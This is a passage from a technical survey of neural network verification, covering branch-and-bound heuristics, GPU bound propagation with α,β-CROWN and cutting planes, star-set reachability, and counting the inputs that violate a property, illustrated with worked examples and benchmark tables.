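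FSB built the smallest trees on all four networks. The counterexample-guided rule needs less computation per split and was fastest on the deep network, averaging 7.1 seconds against 10.3 for FSB, but its mean was worse than BaBSR's on two networks. The medians are very small, so a few difficult instances determine the means.

FSB looks one split ahead. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks two splits ahead, but only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice duplicates the most work. Its version for Marabou simulates a split and counts the neurons that become stable on each side. If the counts are a and b, the score is ab/(a + b + 1), which favours balanced splits: five and five scores 2.3, while nine and one scores 0.8. The simulation can also fix a neuron's state throughout the subproblem. For example, a neuron is always active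 there if it is active on both sides of a split on another neuron.

Davis and colleagues report running times and solved instances, but not tree sizes. On one benchmark of 235 queries, Marabou with BaBSR solved 30 without lookahead and 47 with it, though several similar settings reached only 36. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved 619 of 1,072 queries, compared with 617 for FSB, and was 15 to 24 percent faster on true properties that needed branching. Looking further ahead thus seems to help much less when the existing rule already simulates its splits, as FSB does.

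### Choosing which subproblem comes next

To prove a true property, a verifier has to discard every leaf. If the splitting rule depends only on the subproblem, the tree is the same whatever order the verifier visits the subproblems in. When a property is violated, the search stops at the first counterexample, so with a good order the verifier may explore only a small part of the tree.

*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. Its verifier, ABONN, gives priority to subproblems whose bounds violate the property by a wide margin and to those deeper in the tree, where fewer neurons are relaxed and an apparent violation is more likely to be real. Since this ranking can mislead, ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, which gives a bonus to branches it has rarely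 visited. Oliva, a verifier from Zhang and colleagues, uses the same ranking. One version always follows it, while another uses simulated annealing and sometimes picks a less promising branch at random, but does so less often as the search goes on.

ABONN and Oliva's greedy version each settled more than three times as many problems on photograph classifiers as a baseline that takes subproblems in order of creation, but only about as many on digit classifiers. ABONN settled 248 problems on three photograph classifiers, against the baseline's 76, and 149 on two digit classifiers, against 154. Oliva's greedy version settled 377 against 115 on photographs and 162 against 161 on digits. On two photograph classifiers, Oliva's greedy version was typically two and a half to three times faster than the baseline when the property was violated, and about equally fast when it held.

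The baseline makes these gains look larger than they are. Both papers treat processing subproblems in the order they were created as standard, but Bunel and colleagues' implementation already took the subproblem with the worst bound first. The two verifiers also settled more problems than α,β-CROWN, but on an eight-core CPU machine, and α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs.

On the deepest photograph classifier, ABONN was also faster on true properties, which is hard to explain. Its developers suspect that the new order led to better choices of neurons, but in their pseudocode the choice depends only on the subproblem, so the order should not affect it.

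### Relational properties

Relational properties such as global robustness involve two runs of the network. Bounding each run separately ignores how close the two inputs are. In the small network, the triangle relaxation gives 0 ≤ f ≤ 3 for each run, so these bounds allow the outputs to differ by up to 3 even if the inputs are almost identical.

Fukuda and colleagues' 2026 paper on relational properties presents SABRE, a verifier that tracks the difference between the two runs at each neuron. Δz is the difference in a neuron's pre-activation, and Δh is the difference in its output. A ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so Δh lies between 0 and Δz. If Δz can have either sign, SABRE relaxes this condition. Splitting on the sign of Δz removes the error that the relaxation adds.

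Suppose each input of the small network may move by at most 0.1, and we want to prove that f changes by at most 0.25. Both values of Δz lie in [−0.2, 0.2], and the relaxation allows f to rise by 0.3. Splitting on the sign of Δz for neuron 1 lowers this bound to 0.2 where Δz is negative or zero, but leaves it at 0.3 where Δz is positive. Splitting the positive part on neuron 2 gives 0.2 in both parts. The tree has the same shape as the one for a single run, and its three leaves prove that f rises by at most 0.2. Swapping the two inputs shows that f also falls by at most 0.2, so the property holds.

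Unlike ordinary ReLU splitting, this method is incomplete, because knowing the sign of Δz does not make the network linear. For example, if z rises by 2, h rises by 2 when z starts at 0, by 1 when it starts at −1, and not at all when it starts at −2. SABRE may therefore run out of splits before it reaches an answer. Splitting individual neurons in both runs makes the method complete, provided the bounds at fully fixed leaves are exact, but up to twice as many neurons may then need fixing.

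SABRE chooses its splits with an estimate similar to BaBSR's. Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 problems about aircraft networks and classifiers of digits, photographs and traffic signs. It solved more problems than methods that split individual neurons, and it was faster.

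## Bound propagation on GPUs: α,β-CROWN and related verifiers

The running time of branch-and-bound is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time needed to bound each one. Good splits reduce the number of subproblems, while the verifiers in this section mainly reduce the time per subproblem by computing bounds on a graphics processor (GPU) instead of solving linear programs. On one classifier of small photographs, BaBSR took about 2.3 seconds per subproblem with linear programs, while β-CROWN, a GPU method using the same splitting rule, took about 0.0004 seconds. Both figures are calculated from the average times and branch counts in *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

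### Why linear programs are slow

Each step of the simplex method depends on the one before, but a GPU is fast only when it can do thousands of similar calculations at once. Linear-programming solvers therefore usually run on CPUs and take subproblems one at a time, or a few at a time on several cores. Li and colleagues rejected linear programs for this reason, even for the minor task of finding candidate counterexamples. α,β-CROWN works on thousands of subproblems in parallel, and waiting for a CPU solver would delay them all.

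Bound propagation, like running the network, consists mostly of matrix multiplications. All subproblems share the same weights and differ only in their neuron bounds and in which ReLUs the search has fixed. A verifier can therefore stack the data of several hundred subproblems in one array and bound them all in one pass.

### The backward pass

The usual form of this pass is CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced. It starts at the output and works back to the input, and at each layer it holds a linear bound on f. Passing a linear layer only takes a substitution. At a ReLU layer, suppose the verifier already has the lower bound

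f ≥ a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ + c

and wants to express it in the pre-activations zⱼ, which lie between lⱼ and uⱼ. It replaces each hⱼ as follows:

- If the neuron is stable or the search has fixed it, hⱼ is zⱼ or 0.
- If the neuron is unstable and aⱼ ≥ 0, the verifier uses hⱼ ≥ αⱼzⱼ, with a slope αⱼ between 0 and 1.
- If the neuron is unstable and aⱼ < 0, it uses the upper edge of the triangle, hⱼ ≤ uⱼ(zⱼ − lⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ).

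An upper bound on f is computed the same way, with the last two rules exchanged. The pass ends at the input with a linear function of x, which can be minimized over a box without a solver by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper limit.

For the small network, the upper bound starts from f = h1 + h2. The upper edges give f ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 + (z2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2, so f ≤ 3, as in the linear program.

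### Optimising the lower slope

Every line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so every choice of α is sound. The choice can change the bound a lot, though, and the best slope depends on the subproblem. In the small network, using the same slope for both neurons gives f ≥ α(z1 + z2) = 2α·x1. On the square, this bound is −2 for α = 1 and 0 for α = 0, and 0 is the true minimum. If x1 is at least 0.5, α = 0 still gives 0, but α = 1 gives the exact minimum of 1.

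CROWN sets the slopes by a quick rule. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats them as parameters and improves them by gradient steps. The bound is sound after every step, so the verifier can stop at any point.

If the neuron bounds l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same result as a linear program with the triangle relaxation. Xu and colleagues point out that gradient steps can produce tighter bounds. The values of l and u in later layers also come from backward passes, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Improving those slopes shrinks the triangles in later layers. A linear program must keep its triangles fixed, because treating l and u as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

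### Split constraints and β

When the search fixes a ReLU, the backward pass replaces it with z or 0 but ignores the split's inequality, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0. The search can then get stuck on a subproblem that contains no inputs. Suppose x1 lies between 0.1 and 1, and the property is that f stays above 0.1. The true minimum is 0.2, so the property holds. In the subproblem where both neurons are inactive, the pass computes f = 0, so it cannot discard the subproblem, and no neuron remains to be split. Yet the subproblem is empty, because x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 together require x1 ≤ 0.

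Xu and colleagues proved that branch-and-bound with these bounds alone is incomplete. Their verifier therefore fell back on linear programs once 12,000 subproblems were open. Whenever a linear program discarded a subproblem, the verifier next tried to discard its parent, which would remove the whole subtree.

β-CROWN brings the inequalities into the backward pass as Lagrange multipliers, which are non-negative weights on constraints. Where x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, subtracting a non-negative multiple of either expression can only raise a value, so

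x1 ≤ x1 − β₁(x1 + x2) − β₂(x1 − x2)

Setting both multipliers to 0 gives x1 ≤ 1 over the box. Setting both to 1/4 gives x1 ≤ 1/2, and setting both to 1/2 cancels the right side to 0, so x1 ≤ 0. All three bounds are sound. Gradient steps can optimise β together with α.

The same method works on the empty subproblem above. Adding β times each expression to the lower bound gives f ≥ 2β·x1 ≥ 0.2β. At β = 1 the bound is 0.2, which is enough to discard the subproblem. The bound grows without limit as β increases, which shows that the subproblem contains no inputs.

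In a deep network, the bound-propagation pass adds β to a neuron's coefficient or subtracts it at that neuron's layer, so the pass takes hardly more time than it would without β. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed neuron bounds, the best α and β give the optimum of the linear program with its split constraints. Branch-and-bound is therefore complete without a linear-programming solver.

### The first GPU verifiers

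Bunel, De Palma and others developed a different GPU method, Lagrangian decomposition, at about the same time. It gives neighbouring layers separate copies of the values they share, which splits the relaxation into small, easy problems, and uses multipliers to penalise differences between the copies. The method converges to the same bound as the triangle relaxation, and De Palma and colleagues could solve several hundred such relaxations at once on one GPU. Xu and colleagues object that each subproblem typically needs hundreds of iterations.

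Wang and colleagues compared these verifiers on three convolutional networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, that classify small photographs. They tested 100 robustness properties on each network, with a time limit of one hour. β-CROWN ran on one CPU and one GPU. The times for the other verifiers come from their developers, so the hardware may differ.

| Verifier | Base: mean seconds | Base: mean branches | Base: timeouts | Wide: mean seconds | Deep: mean seconds |
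|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, with linear programs | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% | 2,871 | 2,751 |
| Fast and Complete, BaBSR splits | 695 | 119,523 | 17% | 496 | 106 |
| Lagrangian decomposition, FSB splits | 309 | 38,239 | 7% | 166 | 10.5 |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR splits | 226 | 509,609 | 6% | 118 | 6.1 |
| β-CROWN, FSB splits | 118 | 208,018 | 3% | 78 | 5.7 |

Comparing rows with the same splitting rule isolates the effect of the bounding method. β-CROWN was 3 times faster than Fast and Complete on Base and 17 times faster on Deep. It was also about twice as fast as Lagrangian decomposition on all three networks. A timeout counts as a full hour, so a few hard properties dominate these averages. On Base, three timeouts account for 108 seconds of the 118-second average in the last row.

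These verifiers are effective more because they examine many subproblems than because any single bound is tight. On one digit classifier, a single CROWN pass proved 1 percent of 200 images robust in 0.1 seconds per image. β-CROWN with branch-and-bound proved 70.5 percent in 21 seconds per image. An attack showed that no verifier could exceed 76.5 percent. A semidefinite relaxation, which can be tighter than linear ones, proved 43.4 percent but took more than 20 hours per image.

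### Cutting planes from a MILP solver

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, noticed that a MILP solver sometimes solved instances on which the GPU verifiers timed out. Its cutting planes left little or no branching to do. β-CROWN could not use these cuts, which can combine neurons from any layers and the binary variables d of the big-M encoding.

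Their extension, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut its own multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits. In the small network, Anderson and colleagues' formulation supplied the cuts h1 ≤ x2 + 1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. With a multiplier of 1 for each, the pass computes

f ≤ h1 + h2 + (x2 + 1 − h1) + (1 − x2 − h2) = 2

and proves that f stays below 2.5 without a split.

GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from the commercial solver CPLEX, which runs on the CPU with branching switched off while the GPU searches. The search applies new cuts to every open subproblem as they arrive, without ever pausing for the solver. It takes the easiest subproblems first, the reverse of Bunel and colleagues' order, so that it can use the stronger cuts that arrive later on the hard ones.

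On Base, the average number of branches fell from 208,018 to 2,581, and GCP-CROWN solved every property on all three networks in under 5 seconds on average. Most of the drop in average time on Base, from 118 to 4 seconds, comes from the three properties that had timed out before. A harder benchmark of 30 properties from the 2021 competition gives clearer evidence. Attacks had already refuted three of the properties, and GCP-CROWN proved 23 of the other 27, while the best three tools in the competition had proved 11 each.

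### Cuts from solved branches

A MILP solver may find no cuts for a large network before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, instead obtain cuts from the search itself. If the verifier discards a subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, no counterexample has this combination, so the cut

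d1 + d3 ≥ 1

is valid everywhere. This is a learned clause, like NeuralSAT's, written as a linear inequality. Bound propagation can use it before the search has fixed either neuron, because it also restricts fractional values of d.

As with learned clauses, cuts that involve fewer neurons help more. The method, BICCOS, therefore scores the neurons on the path to the discarded subproblem by their influence and tries to drop some of them from the cut. If the verifier can still discard the subproblem without the split on neuron 3, the cut becomes d1 ≥ 1, which fixes the state of neuron 1 for the rest of the search. BICCOS also grows many shallow trees before the main search to collect cuts from different combinations of splits.

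The original GCP-CROWN could not handle a cut that contains d for a neuron the search has already fixed. BICCOS adds multipliers for such neurons, so all subproblems can share one list of cuts.

### Clipping the input region

Splits and cuts do not directly improve the bounds l and u of hidden neurons. Recomputing these bounds after every split would take a backward pass for each one, and a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) report in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing implementations therefore compute neuron bounds once, at the start, and then optimise only the output bound. This loses much of the advantage over linear programs that Xu and colleagues described.

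Clip-and-Verify tightens the neuron bounds using inequalities the verifier has already computed. For example, the first pass on the small network gives f ≤ x1 + 2, so f is below 2.5 wherever x1 is below 0.5, and only the part of the square with x1 ≥ 0.5 still needs checking. In that part, both pre-activations range from −0.5 to 2, and the triangle relaxations give f ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. The proof takes two bounds instead of the five that ReLU splitting needed.

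This step is called relaxed clipping. For each inequality and each input, a short formula gives the smallest box that still contains all the points left to check. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds on the smaller box. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds to propagate the bounds again. When the verifier splits on inputs, it clips after the split, because the parent's inequality can then remove a different part of each half.

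Complete clipping tightens the bounds of selected neurons directly, using multipliers for the inequalities. For a single inequality, it finds the best multiplier exactly by sorting the multiplier values at which a coefficient changes sign. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time and can stop before reaching the best bound. In the earlier example with x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, changing either multiplier alone from zero leaves the bound at x1 ≤ 1, although changing both gives x1 ≤ 0. The loss was small in Zhou and colleagues' tests, where the mean error was close to that of Gurobi stopped after ten simplex iterations, and a round took 0.0028 seconds instead of 2.47.

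The table shows the number of subproblems and the total time on three benchmarks that need input splitting. One uses the ACAS Xu networks, one tests whether neural controllers are stable, and one uses networks for databases and video streaming.

| Clipping | Aircraft: subproblems | Seconds | Controllers: subproblems | Seconds | Databases and streaming: subproblems | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
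| None | 7.2 million | 281 | 142 million | 115 | 4.4 million | 1,581 |
| Relaxed | 3.1 million | 151 | 92 million | 99 | 2.7 million | 1,194 |
| Relaxed, after the split | 2.6 million | 150 | 66 million | 98 | 2.3 million | 1,166 |
| Complete | 1.5 million | 169 | 5.3 million | 84 | 2.1 million | 2,846 |

Complete clipping reduced the number of controller subproblems by 96 percent but the running time by only 27 percent. On the database and streaming networks, it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so comparisons among the other three rows are more reliable. Clipping increased the number of properties proved by one on the aircraft benchmark and by none on the other two.

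It made more difference on image classifiers, where the verifier splits on ReLUs. Zhou and colleagues' results also show how clipping combines with the two kinds of cuts. The table gives the number of properties proved, with the total instances in the column headings.

| Cuts | Clipping | Photographs, small convolutional (30) | Photographs, residual (72) | Photographs, 100 classes (200) | Photographs, 200 classes (200) |
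|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 20 | 60 | 119 | 135 |
| None | yes | 22 | 63 | 126 | 140 |
| MILP solver | no | 25 | 63 | – | – |
| MILP solver | yes | 27 | 64 | – | – |
| BICCOS | no | 25 | 63 | 121 | 138 |
| BICCOS | yes | 27 | 64 | 131 | 144 |
| Upper limit | | 29 | 72 | 168 | 157 |

On the two smaller benchmarks, BICCOS proved as many properties as the MILP solver's cuts did, and it took half the time per proved property on the first. It also works on the two larger benchmarks, but there it adds only two or three properties on its own, fewer than clipping does. BICCOS and clipping together add 12 properties on the first of these larger benchmarks and 9 on the second.

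### Inequalities across several neurons

The triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately, whatever the choice of α. Multi-neuron relaxations add inequalities that link several neurons. In the small network, h1 and h2 can each reach 2, but the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 would prove the property immediately. Computing such inequalities for a whole network is slow. MN-BaB, a verifier that combines multi-neuron inequalities with branch-and-bound, proved 19 of 30 properties on a 2022 competition benchmark, while α,β-CROWN with GCP-CROWN proved 25.

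In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute multi-neuron relaxations for only a few neurons. They choose these neurons using existing branching rules, since the triangle relaxation of a neuron worth splitting is usually too loose. The verifier first bounds every neuron separately, then adds inequalities for the chosen group, tightens the bounds and repeats. Unlike BICCOS, this method works before the first split.

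They built the method into Marabou and tested it on fully connected digit classifiers. It solved 49 percent more queries than base Marabou and took 17 percent less time. The gain is large, but base Marabou is much weaker than the GPU verifiers on image classifiers, so it is unclear whether α,β-CROWN would benefit as much.

### CORA and PyRAT

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, propagate zonotopes forwards instead of linear bounds backwards. A zonotope represents every neuron's value as a linear expression in shared variables e₁, e₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. Linear layers transform these expressions exactly, and each unstable ReLU adds a new variable for its approximation error.

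On the square, e₁ = x1 and e₂ = x2. The standard zonotope relaxation of a ReLU with bounds −2 and 2 is h = z/2 + 1/2 + e/2, with a new e for each neuron. Adding the two outputs gives

f = x1 + 1 + e₃/2 + e₄/2

so f lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound equals CROWN's. The lower bound is worse than the 0 that α = 0 gives, because the upper and lower edges of this relaxation are parallel, which amounts to fixing α at 1/2. In return, one forward pass bounds every neuron in the network, whereas CROWN needs a backward pass for each bound. The price is that the expressions get longer with every unstable neuron.

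According to the teams' descriptions in Ladner and colleagues, CORA processes zonotopes in batches on a GPU and splits inputs and neurons at the same time. It repeatedly encloses the inputs that might still violate the property and continues with this smaller set, much like clipping. PyRAT uses several kinds of zonotopes, including relational zonotopes that can compare several networks or inputs. It splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones, and accounts for rounding errors when run on a CPU. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists PyRAT on a machine without a GPU, but a year later PyRAT competed on one with a GPU.

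Zhou and colleagues reprint results from the 2024 competition, which predate that change. On the aircraft networks, CORA proved 134 properties, PyRAT 137 and α,β-CROWN 138, but CORA and PyRAT took more than five times as long as α,β-CROWN. On the photographs with 100 classes, PyRAT proved 68 properties, compared with 119 for β-CROWN in Zhou and colleagues' own run. Zonotopes are thus competitive on small networks, where input splitting quickly tightens any relaxation, but have so far been weaker on large image classifiers.

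### Memory, small networks and deep trees

GPU memory limits how many subproblems fit in a batch, because the verifier stores separate bounds and coefficients for every layer of each subproblem. Xu and colleagues bounded 400 subproblems at a time on the Base network but 200 on the Wide and Deep networks. Memory and time also limit how far a verifier can optimise the hidden neurons' bounds. In a network with L layers of d neurons, using a separate set of slopes for each neuron's bounds takes on the order of L²d² parameters. Wang and colleagues let all neurons in a layer share one set, which reduces the number to L²d but loosens the bounds.

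On small networks, tight bounds can matter more than speed. For fully connected digit classifiers with five or eight layers of 100 or 200 neurons, Wang and colleagues used up to 80 percent of the time budget to tighten some of the neuron bounds with a MILP solver before running β-CROWN.

Fast bounds also do not stop the tree from growing exponentially. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that a neural controller stabilises a simulated quadrotor from any starting state in a large region. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems. Complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems, or about 14,000 per second. For a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished within three days, taking 29 hours. On the photographs with 100 classes, the best combination of cuts and clipping still could not prove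 37 properties that attacks had also failed to refute.

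## Exact output sets and counting the inputs that violate a property

The verifiers described so far return either one counterexample or a proof that none exists. A single counterexample to ACAS Xu property 2, for example, does not show whether the network fails on one encounter in ten or one in a billion. Exact reachability computes the whole set of outputs that a network can produce, and counting methods measure the share of inputs that violate a property.

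### Pushing a set through the network

Exact reachability runs the network on a set of inputs instead of a single input. The set starts as a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, and a linear layer turns one polytope into another. At each ReLU, the method finds the range of the pre-activation z over the set and, if the neuron is unstable, cuts the polytope at z = 0. It leaves the piece with z ≥ 0 unchanged and sets z to 0 in the other piece. After the last layer, the union of the pieces is exactly the set of possible outputs.

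In the small network f, the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 cut the square into four triangles. On the left triangle f is 0, and on each of the other three it takes every value from 0 to 2, so the output set of f is exactly [0, 2]. This set is enough to check any threshold. For example, f stays below 2.5 but not below 1.5.

Each piece belongs to one activation pattern that some input produces, so the method skips impossible patterns. But it has to visit every possible one, whereas branch-and-bound can discard many of them with one bound.

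### Star sets

The running time depends heavily on how a program stores the polytopes. If it stores each one as a list of inequalities, cutting it is easy, because a cut adds one inequality. But nobody knows an efficient way to compute the inequalities of the polytope that a linear layer produces in high dimensions. Converting to a list of corners doesn't help, because a 784-dimensional box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

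Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, use star sets, which make both operations cheap. A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and linear inequalities on the coefficients α:

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d }

A layer with weights W and biases b replaces c with Wc + b and each vᵢ with Wvᵢ, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. Each coordinate z is a linear function of α, so the cut z ≥ 0 adds one row to C and d. Setting a coordinate to 0 zeroes that position in c and in every basis vector. The number of coefficients never grows, so a star for an ACAS Xu network has five of them even in a layer with 50 neurons.

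For the square, the centre is (0, 0), the basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both coefficients lie in [−1, 1]. The first layer changes the basis vectors to (1, 1) and (1, −1). Cutting at the first neuron gives one star with the same basis vectors and the extra inequality α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, and another with basis vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the extra inequality α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0. Cutting both stars at the second neuron gives the four triangles. The coefficients still equal the inputs x1 and x2, so adding the inequality f ≥ 1.5 to each final star leaves all the counterexamples to "f stays below 1.5".

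Finding the range of z still requires solving linear programs. The range of a zonotope can be computed with a simple sum, so *Verification of piecewise deep neural networks* uses zonotopes as a first check, which greatly reduces the number of linear programs to solve.

### Results on the aircraft networks

Tran and colleagues built star sets into a tool called NNV. For one ACAS Xu network and the input region of property 3, the exact output set consisted of 421 stars, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns. They then tested a stricter condition on the same outputs, which 60 of the stars violated. NNV assembled the complete set of counterexamples in about one second because it already had the stars. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), which stores polytopes in a different exact form, reuses output sets in the same way for properties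 1 and 2 because they share an input region.

On average, NNV was 19 times faster than Reluplex, but it used 90 processor cores and Reluplex does not run in parallel. For property 3 on the same network, Reluplex took 653 seconds. NNV took 790 seconds on one core, 80 on ten and 31 on 90. The gain therefore came from running in parallel, which suits star sets because each piece can be processed independently. The average also includes several networks on which Tran and colleagues report that property 2 holds, although Katz and colleagues had found it violated on 35 of 36 networks. The two groups probably tested different versions of the property.

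*NNV* (2020) describes a later version of the tool that used only four cores to settle property 3 on all 45 networks in 1,371 seconds and property 4 in 470 seconds. NNV also has an approximate mode that keeps a single star instead of cutting it, and adds a new coefficient for each unstable neuron, constrained by the triangle relaxation. This mode took 52 seconds for property 3 but proved it on only 29 of the 42 networks where it holds.

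*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) presents the method behind the verifier nnenum. The original algorithm processes all pieces layer by layer, so it computes no outputs until late in the run and must store every piece. Depth-first search follows one piece to the output before returning to the others, which uses much less memory and often finds a violation early. It raised the number of instances settled within ten minutes each on a laptop from about 90 to 120, out of 180 for properties 1 to 4. With all the paper's optimisations, nnenum settled all 180, each in under ten minutes.

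*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) applies star sets to other piecewise linear activation functions. Its exact analysis of property 2 timed out after 48 hours on three ACAS Xu networks.

### Too many pieces

With five inputs, geometry limits the number of pieces. Image classifiers have hundreds of inputs, so the number of pieces can grow almost as fast as the number of activation patterns. Tran and colleagues proved a digit classifier with 140 neurons robust around one image for ε = 0.0058, but their program ran out of memory for larger ε. On classifiers with 250 or more neurons, exact analysis timed out after an hour. By comparison, Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier handled classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1.

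Current tools therefore use exact sets only when methods that need less computation fail. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, NNV first samples inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries a loose approximation and a tighter one, and runs the exact analysis last, when the network is small enough. The 2026 version of nnenum also combines several levels of approximation with its exact search. It uses less memory for convolutional layers than earlier versions and supports some residual connections.

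Recent work on NNV has mostly extended it to new kinds of networks and questions. *NNV3* (2026) defines star sets over arrays of any shape, with variants for videos, graphs and perturbed network weights. The variants share propagation code, so supporting a new kind of data requires only a new variant and rules for its layers.

NNV's Python successor, n2v, computes exact and approximate sets for PyTorch networks and solves its linear programs in batches. It is fully open source, whereas NNV requires a MATLAB licence. The 2023 work on other activation functions does not compare running times with a MATLAB implementation because its authors had no licence.

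### The violation rate

The violation rate is the share of the input region on which a property fails. For the property that f stays at or below 1.5, the four triangles give it exactly:

| Triangle | f equals | Where f is above 1.5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2·x1 | x1 > 0.75 | 7/16 |
| Top | x1 + x2 | triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 1), (0.75, 0.75) | 1/16 |
| Bottom | x1 − x2 | mirror image of the top | 1/16 |
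| Left | 0 | nowhere | 0 |

The areas add up to 9/16. The square has area 4, so the violation rate is 9/64, or about 14 percent.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, suggest using the violation rate to choose between networks that all violate a property, or to guide training. They also interpret it as the probability of an unsafe action. This interpretation is correct only if all inputs in the region are equally likely, which is rarely true of real aircraft encounters.

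### Why exact counting is hard

Counting is at least as hard as verification, because a count of zero means the property holds. The relevant complexity class is #P, which contains the problems of counting the certificates of an NP problem. The standard example is #3SAT, the problem of counting the truth assignments that satisfy a 3SAT formula.

Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete by reusing Katz and colleagues' translation from 3SAT. They allow only the input values 0 and 1, which excludes the intermediate values that invalidated the original proof. Every satisfying assignment then corresponds to exactly one violating input, so the two counts are equal.

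With continuous inputs, a finite number of violating points has no volume, so the argument needs another step. One can first pass each input through a steep ramp,

r(x) = ReLU(k(x − 1/2)) − ReLU(k(x − 1/2) − 1)

which is 0 below 1/2 and 1 above 1/2 + 1/k. With n inputs in [0, 1], each satisfying assignment now corresponds to a box with a share 1/2ⁿ of the volume, apart from thin bands where some ramp is still rising. These bands cover at most n/k of the volume. If k is larger than n·2ⁿ⁺¹, they cover less than half a box, so multiplying the violation rate by 2ⁿ and rounding gives the number of satisfying assignments. Computing the exact rate is therefore #P-hard for continuous inputs too.

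### Counting with a verifier

Marzari and colleagues' exact counter runs an ordinary complete verifier twice on each box, first to check whether any input violates the property and then to check whether any input satisfies it. If no input violates the property, the box adds nothing to the count. If no input satisfies it, the counter counts the whole box as violating. Otherwise, it splits the box in half and repeats both checks on each half.

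On the small network, cutting the square at x1 = 0.5 and x1 = 0.75 shows that the violation rate is between 12.5 and 25 percent. To the left of 0.5, which is 3/4 of the square, f never exceeds 1.5, and to the right of 0.75, which is 1/8 of the square, it always does. The strip in between contains two diagonal boundaries, which no finite number of boxes can match exactly. The counter therefore treats the inputs as points on a fine grid, so that the halving ends.

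It took more than three hours on random networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, and did not finish within 24 hours when the networks had five or ten inputs.

The approximate method CountingProVe counts violating inputs only in a small, randomly chosen part of the input box. It repeatedly samples violating inputs, cuts the box at their median so that each side contains about half of them, and keeps one side at random. Any given violating input remains after s cuts with probability 1/2ˢ, so multiplying the number that remain by 2ˢ gives the right total on average, no matter how inaccurate the medians are.

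CountingProVe divides this estimate by 2^β to get a lower bound that is probably correct. By Markov's inequality, the result is too high with probability at most 2^(−β). The method repeats this t times and keeps the smallest result, which is too high only if all t results are, so the probability falls to at most 2^(−βt). Counting the inputs that meet the property gives an upper bound in the same way.

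With β = 0.02 and t = 350, each bound fails with probability at most 0.8 percent. Marzari and colleagues report 99 percent confidence for the interval, but either bound can fail, so the guarantee that both hold is closer to 98.4 percent. Using a larger β with fewer repetitions takes less time but widens the interval. For a network with a true rate of 55.2 percent, the standard setting gave an interval of 54.1 to 57.5 percent in 34 minutes, while β = 1.5 and t = 5 gave 19 to 84 percent in 32 seconds.

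CountingProVe took about four hours on each ACAS Xu network that violates property 2. Its intervals for the violation rate were 2.8 percentage points wide on average, and no upper bound exceeded 5.3 percent. The violations therefore occupy a small part of the input region, but they are far more than isolated points.

Baluta and colleagues had already studied counting in 2019 with a tool called NPAQ. It handles binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, so it can translate the question into a Boolean formula and estimate the number of solutions with an approximate counter. Its answers come with a statistical guarantee but do not carry over to ordinary networks because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, binarizing a network generally changes which inputs violate a property.

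### Probabilistic branch-and-bound

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents PV, an algorithm that bounds the violation rate without exact counting or statistical error. PV divides the input region into boxes and bounds the output on each with CROWN. The total probability of the boxes that certainly violate the property is a lower bound on the violation rate, and 1 minus the total probability of the boxes that certainly meet it is an upper bound. PV then splits the most probable undecided boxes. Both bounds are valid whenever it stops, and inputs need not be equally likely.

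The table compares PV on property 2 with two later tools from Marzari's group: ProVe_SLR, which counts exactly, and ε-ProVe, which gives an upper bound that holds with 99.9 percent confidence.

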